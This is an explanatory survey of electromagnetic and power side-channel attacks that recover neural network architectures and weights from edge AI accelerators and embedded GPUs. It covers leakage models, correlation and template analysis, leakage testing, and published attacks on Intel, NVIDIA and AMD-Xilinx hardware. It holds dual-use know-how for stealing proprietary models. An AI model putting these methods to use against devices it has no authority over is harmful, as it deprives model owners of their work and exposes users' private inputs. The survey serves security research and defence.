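# Electromagnetic extraction attacks on commercial edge AI accelerators and embedded GPUs

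## How electromagnetic emissions reveal a neural network

An electromagnetic extraction attack recovers secret details of a neural network from the faint signals a chip radiates while running it. The attacker holds a probe near the chip, records the signal over many runs and infers the computation that produced it. The attack doesn't require a software flaw. These signals are a side channel, a physical by-product of computing, like power use or timing, that reveals something about the computation. Researchers began using side channels in the 1990s to extract secret keys from smart cards. Neural networks became a target much later. In 2019, an attack named CSI NN recovered them from microcontrollers, and researchers have since attacked commercial chips sold to run them.

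An edge accelerator, such as Google's Edge TPU, is a chip built to run trained neural networks inside a device in the field, like a camera or a drone, rather than in a data centre. An embedded GPU is a small graphics processor that shares a chip with a CPU, as in NVIDIA's Jetson modules. In both cases, whoever buys the device has physical possession of the hardware that runs someone else's network.

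### Why a working chip radiates

Digital chips consist mostly of CMOS gates, tiny switches whose outputs sit at 0 or 1. Peeters, Standaert and Quisquater (2007), in *Power and Electromagnetic Analysis*, explain the leak from the behaviour of a single gate. Switching from 0 to 1 charges the gate's output wire, switching from 1 to 0 discharges it, and staying at the same value draws almost no current. Each switch therefore sends a short pulse of current through the chip, which produces a changing magnetic field. Near a long straight wire, the field strength is μI/(2πd), where I is the current, d is the distance from the wire and μ is a constant of the surrounding material, so halving the distance doubles the field. A small loop of wire held nearby turns the changing field into a voltage. A recording of that voltage while the device runs the network is called a trace.

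Distance also determines which parts of a chip the probe can measure separately. On a simple 8-bit microcontroller, Peeters and colleagues found that a loop more than a centimetre away picked up roughly the power consumption of the whole chip, while a loop close to the surface picked up individual parts, such as the bus that carries data to the processor. A small probe can reach the near field, the region close to the chip. In the far field, which lies beyond it, the attacker needs an antenna. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) note in *Kraken* that the boundary depends on the size of the source and the wavelength.

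Different operations produce different signals because they switch different circuits for different lengths of time. A layer that repeats the same multiplication and addition thousands of times leaves a long, regular stretch in the recording, and the next step looks different. Sometimes a person can pick out the layers by eye from a single recording.

It depends on the data because the same operation flips more bits for some values than for others. Overwriting 0000 with 1111 flips four bits; overwriting it with 0001 flips one. The number of bits that change when one value replaces another is the Hamming distance between them. The number of 1 bits in a single value is its Hamming weight. In 2004 Brier, Clavier and Olivier, in *Correlation Power Analysis with a Leakage Model*, put the relation into a formula for power consumption:

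W = a × HD(R, D) + b

Here W is the measured consumption, R is the old value, D is the new value, HD is the Hamming distance between them, and a is a constant. The term b covers noise and the consumption from everything else the chip is doing. If R is zero, the Hamming distance equals the Hamming weight of D, so Hamming weight is a special case of Hamming distance.

The formula treats a flip from 0 to 1 the same as a flip from 1 to 0, although Peeters and colleagues could tell the two apart, most clearly in the radiation, where the peaks had opposite signs. Correcting for the difference improved the match between predicted and measured power only from 0.975 to 0.985, where 1 is perfect, so counting flips works well without the correction, at least on a chip that simple.

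### What a thief can take

In this field, hyperparameters are the settings that define a network's architecture: the types of layer, their sizes, the stride (how far a filter moves at each step), the padding (extra values around the edge of an image) and the activation functions. Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025), in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, compare the architecture to a blueprint. Knowing it saves a competitor some of the trial and error of design. It also helps an attacker prepare other attacks, most of which assume the attacker already knows the architecture.

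To copy a neural network, an attacker needs its weights as well as its architecture. One of the test networks in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) is a small image classifier with about 550,000 weights. Its architecture fits into a ten-row table, which gives none of the weights' values. An attacker with only the table would still have to collect labelled images and train the network from scratch, which is most of the expense that theft is supposed to avoid.

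A network's parameters are the weights and biases it learns in training. An attacker who has these and the architecture can run the network as their own or study it to find inputs that fool the original. The copy need not be exact. In a simulated attack on their small classifier, with no measurement noise, Qaiss and colleagues got a copy as accurate as the original (84.45 percent) from about 5,000 traces, but even with 150,000 traces some of the weights were slightly wrong. A claim that an attack "recovered the weights" can therefore mean exact values or close approximations, and it may cover only some of the weights. Qaiss and colleagues knew of no attack that had recovered every layer of a trained network of realistic depth from an edge device.

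An attacker may instead want the network's inputs, such as photographs or medical scans, which belong to the user and whose exposure is a loss of privacy. To recover them, the attacker often starts from a known network and solves for the data, whereas weight extraction normally relies on known inputs.

### The running total inside a layer

Most of the work in these networks is multiplying and adding. In a dense layer, each node multiplies each input by a separate weight and adds up the products. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called kernels, across an image. A 3×3 kernel on a black-and-white picture multiplies the nine pixels beneath it by its nine weights, adds up the products, then moves along and repeats this with the same weights. Both kinds of layer may then add a bias and apply an activation function such as ReLU, which turns negative results into zero.

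A chip cannot add a long list of products in one go. It keeps a running total in a small store, the accumulator, and updates it step by step:

s_j = s_(j-1) + w_j x_j, starting from s_0 = 0

The j-th input is x_j, its weight is w_j, and s_j is the partial sum after j steps. With weights 3 and 2 and inputs 5 and 4, the accumulator goes from 0 to 15 to 23.

Partial sums make it feasible to steal weights. Deployed chips often use quantisation, storing weights and inputs in few bits, often 8, to save time and memory. An 8-bit weight has 256 possible values. Guessing all nine weights of a kernel at once from the finished sum would mean trying 256^9 combinations, about 5 × 10^21, while guessing them one at a time from successive partial sums takes 9 × 256, or 2,304, guesses. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) built their attack on NVIDIA's Jetson modules around this observation.

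To test a guess for w_j, the attacker must already know s_(j-1), so an error in one weight can cause an error in the next. Real software may also add the products in a different order or combine several in one step, so the attacker must first learn how the chip computes the sum.

### Template matching

When a property of a network has a modest number of possible values, an attacker can test them all in advance. They run each known configuration on a profiling device, an identical device under their control, and save the trace as a template. They then record a trace from the victim device and find the template that fits it best. This works well for architecture because kernel sizes and strides have few possible values, and changing one usually alters how long the chip works or its pattern of activity.

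Weights have no short menu, but templates can still help if they describe the leakage of a class of values and not of one particular network. Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026), in *Guess My Weight*, collected 50,000 power traces from a microcontroller while changing its weights at random, and sorted the traces by the Hamming weight of one product, w × x. For each class they stored the average signal and its spread. During the attack, every candidate weight assigned each trace to a class, because the inputs were known. They scored a candidate w by adding up

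L(w) = Σ log p(t_i | c_i(w))

where t_i is the i-th trace, c_i(w) the class that the candidate implies for it, and p the probability of seeing such a trace in that class. The candidate with the highest total won. With 171 traces the method found the exact 32-bit value of one first-layer weight 99 percent of the time. They used the same physical board for both phases, however, and reprogrammed it in between, so the result does not tell us how well templates carry over from one chip to its twin.

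### Correlation electromagnetic analysis

Correlation electromagnetic analysis, or CEMA, replaces the library of templates with a prediction. The attacker guesses a secret value, calculates how strongly the chip should leak for each known input if the guess were right, and compares the predictions with the traces. The guess that fits best is kept. The measure of fit is Pearson's correlation coefficient:

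r = Σ(h_i − h̄)(t_i − t̄) / √(Σ(h_i − h̄)² × Σ(t_i − t̄)²)

The h_i are the predicted leakages, the t_i are the measured ones, and a bar marks an average. The coefficient ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 means that the measurements increase exactly linearly with the predictions. Multiplying every measurement by ten, or adding a constant to all of them, does not change the coefficient, so the attacker does not need to know how many volts correspond to one bit.

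As a toy example, suppose the secret weight is 3, the accumulator starts at 0, and the chip leaks exactly the Hamming weight of the new total, with no noise. The attacker supplies the inputs 1, 5, 7 and 10. The chip computes 3, 15, 21 and 30, which in binary are 11, 1111, 10101 and 11110. The attacker sees only signals of strength 2, 4, 3 and 4.

If the attacker guesses 2, the products are 2, 10, 14 and 20, with Hamming weights 1, 2, 3 and 2. The measurements differ from their average by −1.25, 0.75, −0.25 and 0.75, and the predicted weights differ from their average by −1, 0, 1 and 0. Multiplying each pair of differences and adding the results gives 1. The squared differences add up to 2.75 for the measurements and 2 for the predictions, so r = 1/√5.5, or about 0.43. If the attacker guesses 3, the predicted weights are 2, 4, 3 and 4, which match the measurements exactly, so r is 1.

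However, 6 also scores 1. Its products are 6, 30, 42 and 60, each double the true product. Doubling a binary number shifts its bits one place to the left and puts a 0 at the end, so the number of 1s stays the same. This is true for every input, so more inputs would not break the tie.

A known, non-zero value already in the accumulator does help. If it holds 1, the true totals become 4, 16, 22 and 31, with Hamming weights 1, 1, 3 and 5. A guess of 6 now implies totals of 7, 31, 43 and 61, with Hamming weights 3, 5, 4 and 5, and its correlation drops to 0.45. Adding 1 causes different carries in the two sets of sums, so the guessed totals are no longer bit-shifted copies of the true ones.

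| Guess | r, accumulator starts at 0 | r, accumulator starts at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 3 (true) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| 7 | undefined | 0.94 |

When the accumulator starts empty, a guess of 7 predicts a Hamming weight of 3 for all four inputs, and a constant prediction cannot correlate with anything. When the accumulator starts at 1, the same guess correlates almost as well as the true weight, as wrong guesses tend to when there are only four traces.

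The tie between 3 and 6 has a counterpart in real networks. Many store weights as floating-point numbers, which have a sign, a fraction and an exponent. Doubling such a number raises the exponent by one and changes nothing else. Qaiss and colleagues compared the first product in a kernel for the true weight and for the best-scoring candidate with a different exponent. The Hamming weights of the two products differed by 0 or 1 in at least 98 percent of cases. Noisy measurements may not separate the candidates, though perfect ones still can. The difficulty mostly goes away for later weights, whose products the chip adds to a partial sum that is no longer zero. For those weights, the attacker can also use the Hamming distance between the old total and the new one.

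Real traces contain thousands of points in time, so the attacker calculates r at each point and looks for a peak. The peaks are often small. If the attacker can predict only l of the m bits that switch at a given moment, then by Brier and colleagues' formula the correlation shrinks by a factor of √(l/m). When they predicted 4 of 32 bits on one chip, they measured a correlation of about 0.20, compared with 0.26 in theory. Smaller correlations can still be detected, but they require more traces. Chance scatters the estimate by roughly 1/√N for N traces, so a true correlation of 0.01 is hidden by noise at 10,000 traces and clear at a million. Researchers usually track progress by the key rank, which is the position of the true value in the attacker's ordered list of guesses, where 0 means first.

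### Detecting a leak is not the same as using it

Running CEMA across a whole chip and a whole trace would be slow, so researchers generally begin with a cheaper test. Goodwill, Jun and colleagues (2015), in *A testing methodology for side-channel resistance validation*, set out the procedure now known as Test Vector Leakage Assessment, or TVLA, which they had presented at a workshop in 2011. The tester records two sets of traces that differ in one respect. For a neural network, one set might keep a certain weight fixed while the other gives it a new random value each time, with everything else unchanged. At every point in time the tester then computes Welch's t:

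t = (mean_A − mean_B) / √(S_A²/N_A + S_B²/N_B)

S is the standard deviation in each set, and N is the number of traces. By convention, a value above 4.5 or below −4.5 indicates leakage. *BarraCUDA* used the test to choose where to place the probe and to find when each weight affects the signal.

In *A Critical Analysis of ISO 17825*, Whitnall and Oswald give the chance of a false alarm at that threshold as about 0.00001 per point, so a trace of 400,000 points would produce four false alarms on average. Goodwill and colleagues therefore fail a device only if the same point crosses the threshold in the same direction in two independent experiments.

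A genuine alarm still shows only that two averages differ. It does not reveal the weight's value, and the difference may be far too small to exploit. Whitnall and Oswald point out that with enough traces a tester will always find some arbitrarily small difference. If the averages are one hundredth of a standard deviation apart, which statisticians class as a very small effect, about 405,000 traces in each set are enough to bring t to 4.5. The tester can also change the weight at will and hold the rest of the network fixed, which a thief cannot do. Goodwill and colleagues intended the test to work this way, so that a device could fail without anyone having to extract a key. Nor does a pass prove the device safe, since the test may have missed a leak by using too few traces or measuring the wrong thing.

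### What the attacker needs to begin with

Published attacks on weights mostly share a threat model, meaning a set of assumptions about what the attacker knows and can do. The attacker can open the device, place a probe close to the chip, and record its emissions over many runs on varied, known inputs. Sometimes they need to choose the input to simplify the computation, for instance by setting most of its values to zero so that a single weight determines the sum. They know the network's architecture or have already recovered it, and they own an identical device for profiling, on which they can load their own networks.

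Physical access is the easiest of these assumptions to meet, because anyone who buys a smart camera has it. Known inputs are plausible for the first layer, because the attacker can choose what the camera sees, but they must also know how the device preprocesses the image. For deeper layers, they have to calculate the inputs from the weights recovered so far. The profiling device is cheap if the vendor sells the same module to developers, but much harder to get if the only available copies are locked products that cannot run other networks.

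## Why product chips are harder targets than laboratory microcontrollers

A microcontroller is a small, slow computer on a single chip, cheap enough for a thermostat or a fitness band. It carries out roughly one operation at a time, so each operation is easy to distinguish in an electromagnetic trace. Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2019) attacked two microcontrollers in *CSI NN*, and their method is the usual baseline for attacks on faster hardware.

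### The baseline attack

The researchers developed the method on an ATmega328P, an 8-bit chip that gives clean measurements, then repeated it on a 32-bit ARM Cortex-M3 running at 84 MHz. They wrote the networks in C, opened the chip's package to improve the signal, and used start and stop signals to line up the recordings. They assumed an attacker who doesn't know the network's architecture but can feed it random inputs.

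The researchers recovered the weights by applying CEMA to the multiplications. On the ATmega328P, a 32-bit floating-point product fills four 8-bit registers, so they could attack it one byte at a time, with about 1,000 traces, and stop at the leading bits. They recovered one weight of 0.89 as 0.890625. They identified the activation function from its running time, which averaged about 6 microseconds for ReLU and 814 for softmax. Sigmoid and tanh had similar averages, 189 and 185 microseconds, but their shortest runs were 152 and 52 microseconds.

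They could count the neurons by eye in a trace, but the boundaries between layers were faint. To find which layer a neuron was in, they ran CEMA on it twice, first assuming that it received the same inputs as the neurons before it, then that it received those neurons' outputs. The wrong assumption gave a lower correlation.

The Cortex-M3 needed about twice as many measurements. On that chip they copied three larger networks:

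| Network | Original accuracy | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Four hidden layers of 50, 30, 20 and 50 neurons, classifying power traces | 60.9% | 60.87% |
| Four hidden layers of 200 neurons, classifying handwritten digits | 98.16% | 98.15% |
| Three convolutional layers with 8-bit weights, classifying small photographs | 78.47% | 78.11% |

The average weight error in the digit classifier was 0.0025.

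Batina and colleagues present these as full recoveries and say that the attack scales linearly with the size of the network. Later work, some of it co-authored by Batina, is more cautious on both points. In *SoK*, a survey of physical attacks on neural networks, Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024) say that earlier researchers successfully extracted the first layer and inferred from this that whole networks could be extracted. They also simulated copying errors in larger networks and found that MobileNet, a 27-layer image classifier, stayed above 77.8 percent accuracy only if the copied weights correlated with the originals at more than 0.9994. They put the correlation for the best existing attacks at 0.9975.

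Qaiss and colleagues found in noise-free simulations that the number of traces needed grows exponentially with layer depth. For VGG-11, an 11-layer classifier, 500 traces were enough for a close copy of the second layer, 1,000 for the third, 2,000 for the fourth and 5,000 for the fifth. The data reaching a deep layer vary less from one input to the next, which makes the candidates harder to separate. Random inputs, the kind used in *CSI NN*, generally did worse than ordinary photographs.

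### Later attacks on microcontrollers

In *Leaky Nets*, Maji, Banerjee and Chandrakasan (2021) recovered weights from timing, without a statistical attack on signal amplitude. On the ATmega328P, the time a floating-point multiplication takes depends on the mantissas of the two numbers, not their exponents. They tabulated the times for 128 weight mantissas and 128 input mantissas, then found the column that matched an unknown weight. To find the exponent, they set all inputs but one to zero and raised that one from 0 towards 255 until ReLU's running time changed, which happens when the sum changes sign. In their example, the change came at an input of 196, so the weight was about 1/196 of the bias, with the opposite sign. They extended their attacks to an ARM Cortex-M0+ and a custom RISC-V chip.

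Attacks that rely on arithmetic whose duration varies with the data don't carry over from microcontrollers to accelerators, because an accelerator's multipliers normally finish in a fixed number of clock cycles.

Fillo and colleagues instead sought precision with their template attack, but they targeted a single weight in a toy network, on a chip running at 7.37 MHz. The chip also did floating-point multiplication in software, over many instructions, which gave the attackers more leakage than a dedicated circuit would.

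### How many traces an attack needs

Most of what separates a commercial chip from these boards lowers the correlation that CEMA depends on. The textbook *Power Analysis Attacks*, by Mangard, Oswald and Popp (2007), has a rule of thumb for the price of a lower correlation:

N ≈ 28/ρ²

The attacker needs about 28/ρ² traces, where ρ is the correlation for the right guess. This approximation holds when ρ is no more than about 0.2. With N traces, each measured correlation scatters by about 1/√N, so the gap between two guesses scatters by about √(2/N). If the wrong guess has a true correlation of zero, the true gap is ρ. For the attacker to be 99.99 percent sure that the right guess comes out ahead, this gap must be 3.72 times its scatter. Setting ρ = 3.72 × √(2/N) and solving for N gives 2 × 3.72²/ρ², or about 28/ρ².

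Detecting a correlation of 0.1 therefore takes about 2,800 traces, 0.01 takes 280,000, and 0.001 takes 28 million. Batina and colleagues took slightly over a second per trace for one of their larger networks, because they averaged ten runs into each trace. At one trace a second, 2,800 traces take 47 minutes and 28 million take 324 days.

The rule's trace count is closer to a minimum than a forecast. In the 8-bit network in *CSI NN*, a correlation of about 0.1 required around 50,000 traces, while the rule gives 2,800. At another point in the same computation, the correlation was about 0.34 and the attack required 10,000 traces, while the rule gives about 240. One likely reason is that the rule is based on the assumption that wrong guesses have no correlation with the traces, but wrong weights often correlate almost as well as the right one.

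In *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, Brosch, Probst and colleagues (2026) measured a clear case on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure. The right guess had a correlation of 0.79 and the best wrong guess 0.77, and distinguishing them took about 20,000 traces. The rule would give 45, because it assumes wrong guesses have zero correlation. Replacing zero with 0.77 and applying the correction that large correlations require gives about 10,600, which is at least the right order of magnitude.

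### What changes on a commercial chip

**Undocumented hardware and closed compilers.** Batina and colleagues could read their own compiled program and see which registers held each product. Google and NVIDIA do not publish their chips' full circuit designs or all of their compilers' source code, and the compiler may decide the order in which the chip adds up the products. An attacker who gets that order wrong calculates the wrong partial sums even when guessing the right weight. The correlation then falls towards zero, and extra traces don't help. Horváth and colleagues list knowledge of the hardware design as an assumption behind some earlier attacks on FPGAs.

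**Faster clocks.** The Edge TPU and the GPUs in Jetson modules run at several hundred megahertz, so the attacker needs faster recording equipment. Batina and colleagues recorded one of their networks at 500 million points a second, which gives six points per clock cycle at 84 MHz but only about one at the speeds of these chips. Signals from neighbouring cycles also blur together at higher clock speeds. Brosch and colleagues ran their FPGA at only 1 MHz because, at higher speeds, capacitors on the supply line spread each cycle's power consumption into the next. A probe above the chip avoids the supply line, but a probe or amplifier that responds too slowly causes the same blur.

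An accelerator contains a grid of units that multiply and add at the same time. In the design that Brosch and colleagues studied, every unit receives the same input and multiplies it by a different weight. They simulated an attacker who measures the power of the whole grid without noise. With up to about 15 units, the correct weight guess usually had the highest correlation, but beyond that a wrong guess did. On the real FPGA, the attack already failed at eight units.

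More traces would not have made the attack succeed. Because the units share an input, their activity rises and falls together, and a wrong guess can fit the combined signal better than the right one. Averaging over more traces reduces the noise but leaves the wrong guess ahead. The attacker has to pick up signals from fewer units, which requires a small probe close to the chip. Brosch and colleagues put the limit for their FPGA at four units within the probe's range, whereas commercial accelerators have hundreds or thousands of units. Parallel processing also makes some of the simpler steps harder. According to Horváth and colleagues, an attacker often can't simply count the layers in a trace from an FPGA or GPU.

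Parallel activity is less of a problem when the attacker can predict it. In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues modelled 32 GPU threads together and extracted weights from a Jetson with 100,000 to 300,000 traces. *BarraCUDA* had needed millions of traces at a much lower clock speed.

Timing jitter makes product chips harder to attack because CEMA compares the same moment across thousands of traces. The microcontrollers in these experiments ran only the network, and Maji and colleagues made sure every peripheral was idle. A Jetson runs Linux, which can interrupt a program or delay its access to memory. Mohammadi and colleagues name hardware scheduling as another source of unpredictability in traces. A one-microsecond delay moves the leak by 84 cycles on the Cortex-M3 and by 500 cycles on a chip running at 500 MHz.

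If such delays spread the leak evenly over ten positions, only a tenth of the traces line up at any one of them. The correlation drops to about a tenth, so the attacker needs about 100 times as many traces. Attackers can undo part of this by shifting the traces until a recognisable pattern lines up. Batina and colleagues had to realign their traces for each neuron, even on a bare microcontroller with a start signal. A locked product may not provide a start signal, and then the attacker must first find the computation in the recording.

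**Packaging, heat sinks and neighbouring parts.** A heat sink keeps the probe away from the chip, and its metal screens some of the field. If the field is inversely proportional to distance, as it is near a long wire, then moving the probe from half a millimetre to two millimetres leaves a quarter of the signal. With the same noise, a small correlation also falls to about a quarter, so the attack requires about 16 times as many traces. At that distance the probe also picks up signals from more of the chip, which an attack on a parallel accelerator needs to avoid. Removing the heat sink helps, but a hot chip may slow its clock, which adds jitter. Memory chips, voltage regulators and radios on the same board add other signals. Batina and colleagues argue that their attack would work through a closed package with better antennas, but they did not test this.

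In a simulation by Qaiss and colleagues with noise set to match *BarraCUDA*'s measurements, recovering the first layer alone took more than ten million traces, which gives a sense of the combined effect.

### What makes commercial chips easier

Quantisation greatly reduces the number of guesses an attacker must test, since a 32-bit weight has about 4.3 billion possible values and an 8-bit weight has only 256. In some experiments, Batina and colleagues had to assume that weights lay between −5 and 5 and test them in steps of 0.01 to keep the search manageable. With 8-bit weights, an attacker can test every value. This reduces the computation, but not necessarily the number of traces required. Brosch and colleagues argue that the width of the weights affects only the number of guesses, and the attack on the 8-bit network in *CSI NN* needed at least 10,000 traces, compared with about 1,000 in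 the floating-point experiments on the ATmega328P.

Whole numbers also avoid a rounding problem. Qaiss and colleagues worked with 16-bit floating-point numbers, which lose the last digits of a small product when the chip adds it to a large running total. When they changed the second weight in a kernel by the smallest possible step, the partial sum stayed the same for about half of the inputs. For weights late in a long kernel, it almost always stayed the same. The predicted leakage for two neighbouring candidate weights is then nearly identical. A chip that adds 8-bit products in a 32-bit accumulator, like the FPGA design above, loses no digits, so any change to the weight changes the sum unless the input is zero.

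The other advantage is that a profiling device is easy to get. Google and NVIDIA sell their chips on developer boards, along with compilers that accept the buyer's own networks. The attacker can run TVLA on such a board, and can also try different orders of addition on known weights and keep the order that gives the highest correlation. This makes up for much of the missing documentation, but it takes weeks of reverse engineering that a microcontroller doesn't require. It also works only for the types of layer that the attacker can run. Horváth and colleagues warn that there may be nothing to profile if a vendor ships a new layer type and keeps its details secret.

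## Earlier attacks on Intel, AMD-Xilinx and NVIDIA hardware, 2021 to 2024

Between 2021 and 2024, researchers attacked four commercial platforms for running neural networks outside a data centre. Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2, an accelerator on a USB stick, and NVIDIA's Jetson Nano, a small computer with an embedded GPU, were finished products. NVIDIA's open-source NVDLA (NVIDIA Deep Learning Accelerator) and AMD-Xilinx's Deep Learning Processing Unit (DPU) were circuit designs that the researchers loaded onto FPGAs.

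Results from an FPGA do not always apply to a commercial product. AMD-Xilinx supplies the DPU for its own FPGAs, so an FPGA experiment tests it in the form customers use. Customers get NVDLA in manufactured chips, such as those in NVIDIA's Jetson Xavier modules. An FPGA version of NVDLA has different wiring and usually a slower clock, so an attack on it shows that the design leaks, but not how strongly a Jetson Xavier leaks.

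### Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2

The stick plugs into a host computer and runs neural networks for it. In *WaC*, a four-page workshop paper, Won, Chatterjee and colleagues (2021) tried to extract a network's weights from the stick's electromagnetic emissions. They chose a binary neural network, whose weights can only be +1 or −1, so a correlation attack has to test two candidates per weight instead of the 256 for an 8-bit weight. They also assumed that the attacker already knows the architecture. Even so, they recovered only a few weights, according to *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025), which describes a later attack on Google's Edge TPU. Gupta, Jati and Chattopadhyay report in *AI Attacks AI* that the network's computation was also hard to find in the recording.

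In a separate attack, Won and colleagues used only the running time. They timed known networks from two popular families of image classifiers, ResNet and VGG, and fitted a smooth probability curve to each network's times. They then measured the victim's running time and chose the network whose curve was highest at that value. This method can only identify networks that were timed beforehand, and it cannot distinguish between two that take equally long. The group also carried out a cold-boot attack, which reads the model from the host computer's frozen memory instead of measuring a side channel.

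### A simulated attack on 8-bit models

Two authors of *WaC* later studied models prepared with OpenVINO, an open-source toolkit for running networks, mostly on Intel hardware. Jap, Breier and colleagues (2024), in *Side-Channel Analysis of OpenVINO-based Neural Network Models*, did not measure a device running a model. They simulated the leakage with a formula that lets each bit leak by a different amount:

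L(v) = α_0 v_0 + α_1 v_1 + … + α_(n−1) v_(n−1) + ε

Here v is the product of a weight and an input, v_s is one of its n bits, α_s is the strength of that bit's signal, and ε is noise. If every α is 1, the formula gives the Hamming weight of v plus noise. The researchers drew the α values at random around 1, with a standard deviation of either 0.3 or 1. At a standard deviation of 1, about one bit in six has a negative α, so the signal falls when that bit is 1, whereas the Hamming weight model predicts a rise.

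In the simulations, the attacker is assumed to know the architecture and the inputs to each layer. For each case, there were 250 simulated attacks on random weights and 250 on random biases, with 100,000 traces per attack. A further simulation covered the theft of GoogleNet, an image classifier with about 6.8 million parameters. The original model, with 8-bit weights, classifies 62.36 percent of test images correctly.

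| How the bits leak | Attacker's model | Weights exactly right | Biases exactly right | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost equally | Hamming weight | 80.7% | 29.6% | 61.36% |
| Very unequally | Hamming weight | 33.5% | 7.6% | 0.10% |
| Very unequally | Correct α values | 46.7% | 100% | 59.29% |

An accuracy of 0.10 percent is no better than random guessing among the test's 1,000 categories. The wrong biases probably caused most of the loss in accuracy. With the wrong leakage model, they were off by about 26,000 on average, while the average weight error was only 1.04, smaller than in the other two cases. When every bias was right, the copy worked well even though more than half of its weights were wrong. Jap and colleagues expect a leakage model this inaccurate to be rare in practice. They do not explain why an attacker with the correct α values recovers fewer weights than one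 using the Hamming weight on a chip whose bits leak almost equally.

The simulated traces were also much cleaner than real ones. The noise had a standard deviation of about 0.7 times the signal from one bit. By a rough calculation, the correct guess would have a correlation of about 0.9 in the easiest case, compared with 0.1 to 0.34 for the 8-bit network in *CSI NN*. The simulation included no parallel units or timing jitter, and gave the attacker the leakage of each product separately.

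Even under these conditions, the attack got nearly a fifth of the weights wrong in the easiest case. One likely reason is that a weight and its double are nearly tied when the attacker observes only a single product. The study is evidence that a copied 8-bit network can tolerate many small errors, but the simulation could not show whether an Intel device leaks enough to produce such a copy.

### NVIDIA's NVDLA on an FPGA

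NVIDIA publishes the source code of NVDLA, so an attacker can study the circuit. Gupta and colleagues first circulated their attack on it in 2023 and published the final version in 2025. They used an FPGA board made for side-channel research, which had room only for the smallest of NVDLA's three configurations. The accelerator ran at 50 MHz, next to a small processor running Linux. They measured power consumption and timing, not electromagnetic emissions.

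In a convolutional layer, a larger kernel widened each peak in the trace, more padding added peaks, and a longer stride shortened the computation. The researchers could also work out the number of kernels, because this configuration runs at most eight at a time. A layer with 20 kernels, for example, runs them in batches of 8, 8 and 4, which appear as three similar stretches in the trace. Three stretches mean that the layer has between 17 and 24 kernels, and the height of the last one, which rises with the number of active kernels, narrows this to 20. A dense layer with 500 outputs produced 62 long peaks and one short one, since 500 = 62 × 8 + 4.

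Eight classifiers, each a small neural network, automated the attack by reading settings from a trace. They were trained on traces from variants of a four-layer network for recognising handwritten digits. An attacker would need a profiling device with the same NVDLA configuration as the victim's, but would not need to know the victim's architecture.

The test used 100 traces of the first convolutional layer and first pooling layer of LeNet, another small digit classifier. A pooling layer shrinks the data by replacing each small patch with its maximum or average. Accuracy was 100 percent for identifying the convolutional kernel size and 95 percent for telling maximum from average pooling, which people could not do by eye.

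Small error rates compound over a deep network. If the errors are independent, an attacker would recover every tested setting of the two layers from a single trace about 90 percent of the time. For ten such pairs of layers, the probability of recovering every setting falls to about 36 percent. The attacker could reduce the errors by voting across several traces.

The classifiers covered few settings, with convolutional kernels of 3×3, 5×5 or 7×7. The researchers considered only the ReLU activation function because NVDLA's compiler supported no other in this configuration. They did not try to recover weights or inputs. They expect the attack to work on larger networks, which use the same kinds of layer, but did not test any.

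### AMD-Xilinx's encrypted accelerator

AMD-Xilinx supplies the DPU as an encrypted design. Customers can load it onto an FPGA and run networks on it but cannot read the circuit, so an attacker does not know the order in which it sums products. In *Side-Channel-Assisted Reverse-Engineering of Encrypted DNN Hardware Accelerator IP and Attack Surface Exploration*, Gongye, Luo and colleagues (2024) investigated the design through its physical emissions.

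According to Kurian and colleagues, the attack used electromagnetic traces from a Zynq ZU3EG, a chip that combines an FPGA with ordinary processor cores. It recovered a convolutional network's topology (its layers and their arrangement) and the weights of its first two layers, which is more than the few binary weights recovered from Intel's stick. The vendor had encrypted the design to hide its workings, but encryption does not stop the circuit from emitting electromagnetic signals.

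Kurian and colleagues write that the attack did not recover padding, strides, activation functions, or the settings of dense and pooling layers. Without the padding, strides and activation functions of the first two layers, an attacker cannot calculate the inputs to the third. To continue, they would have to get these settings from another attack or guess them. Two layers are also a small part of many real networks.

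### Small networks on the Jetson Nano

When Chmielewski and Weissbart wrote *On Reverse Engineering Neural Network Implementation on GPU* (2021), they knew of no earlier power or electromagnetic attack on a neural network running on a GPU. They removed the Jetson Nano's heat sink and recorded its emissions while it ran a small image classifier with two convolutional layers followed by several dense ones. The device ran a full Linux system and PyTorch, a common neural network framework. The researchers had added a start signal to their own program, but Linux interrupted the computation often enough to misalign the traces.

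The researchers could count the layers by eye because each additional dense layer added a visible peak. They estimated the number of neurons from the running time. Each neuron adds multiplications, and a layer that needs more than the GPU can perform at once takes several steps. Between 30 and 100 neurons, the running time rose roughly linearly.

Even with an average of 50 measurements, the estimate was too imprecise to reliably detect a difference of one neuron. The network's first dense layer had about 400 inputs, so each extra neuron added about 400 multiplications. Divided evenly among the GPU's 128 cores, these would take only three or four clock cycles, or a few billionths of a second at its top speed of 900 MHz. Noise and imperfect alignment easily hide a difference that small.

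Activation functions were easier to identify. After the first convolutional layer, ReLU took 33 to 34 microseconds, tanh 34 to 37, sigmoid 41 to 46 and softmax 123 to 127. The ranges for ReLU and tanh meet at 34 microseconds, but their averages differ by 2.5 microseconds. The ranges for sigmoid and tanh did not overlap, although the two functions had almost the same average on the microcontroller in *CSI NN*. These times are for a layer with 4,704 outputs. A larger layer takes longer, so the attacker must first work out the layer's size.

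Chmielewski and Weissbart left recovering the weights and the settings of convolutional layers to later work. They expected both to be hard, partly because the attacker does not know how the GPU performs multiplications. *BarraCUDA*, by Horvath and colleagues, targeted the weights on the Jetson Nano and Orin Nano.

### Telling 15 known networks apart

Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024), in *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU*, also attacked a Jetson Nano, but one running much larger networks. They assumed it was running one of 15 published image classifiers, each with 2.5 million to 43.3 million parameters, and tried to identify which one.

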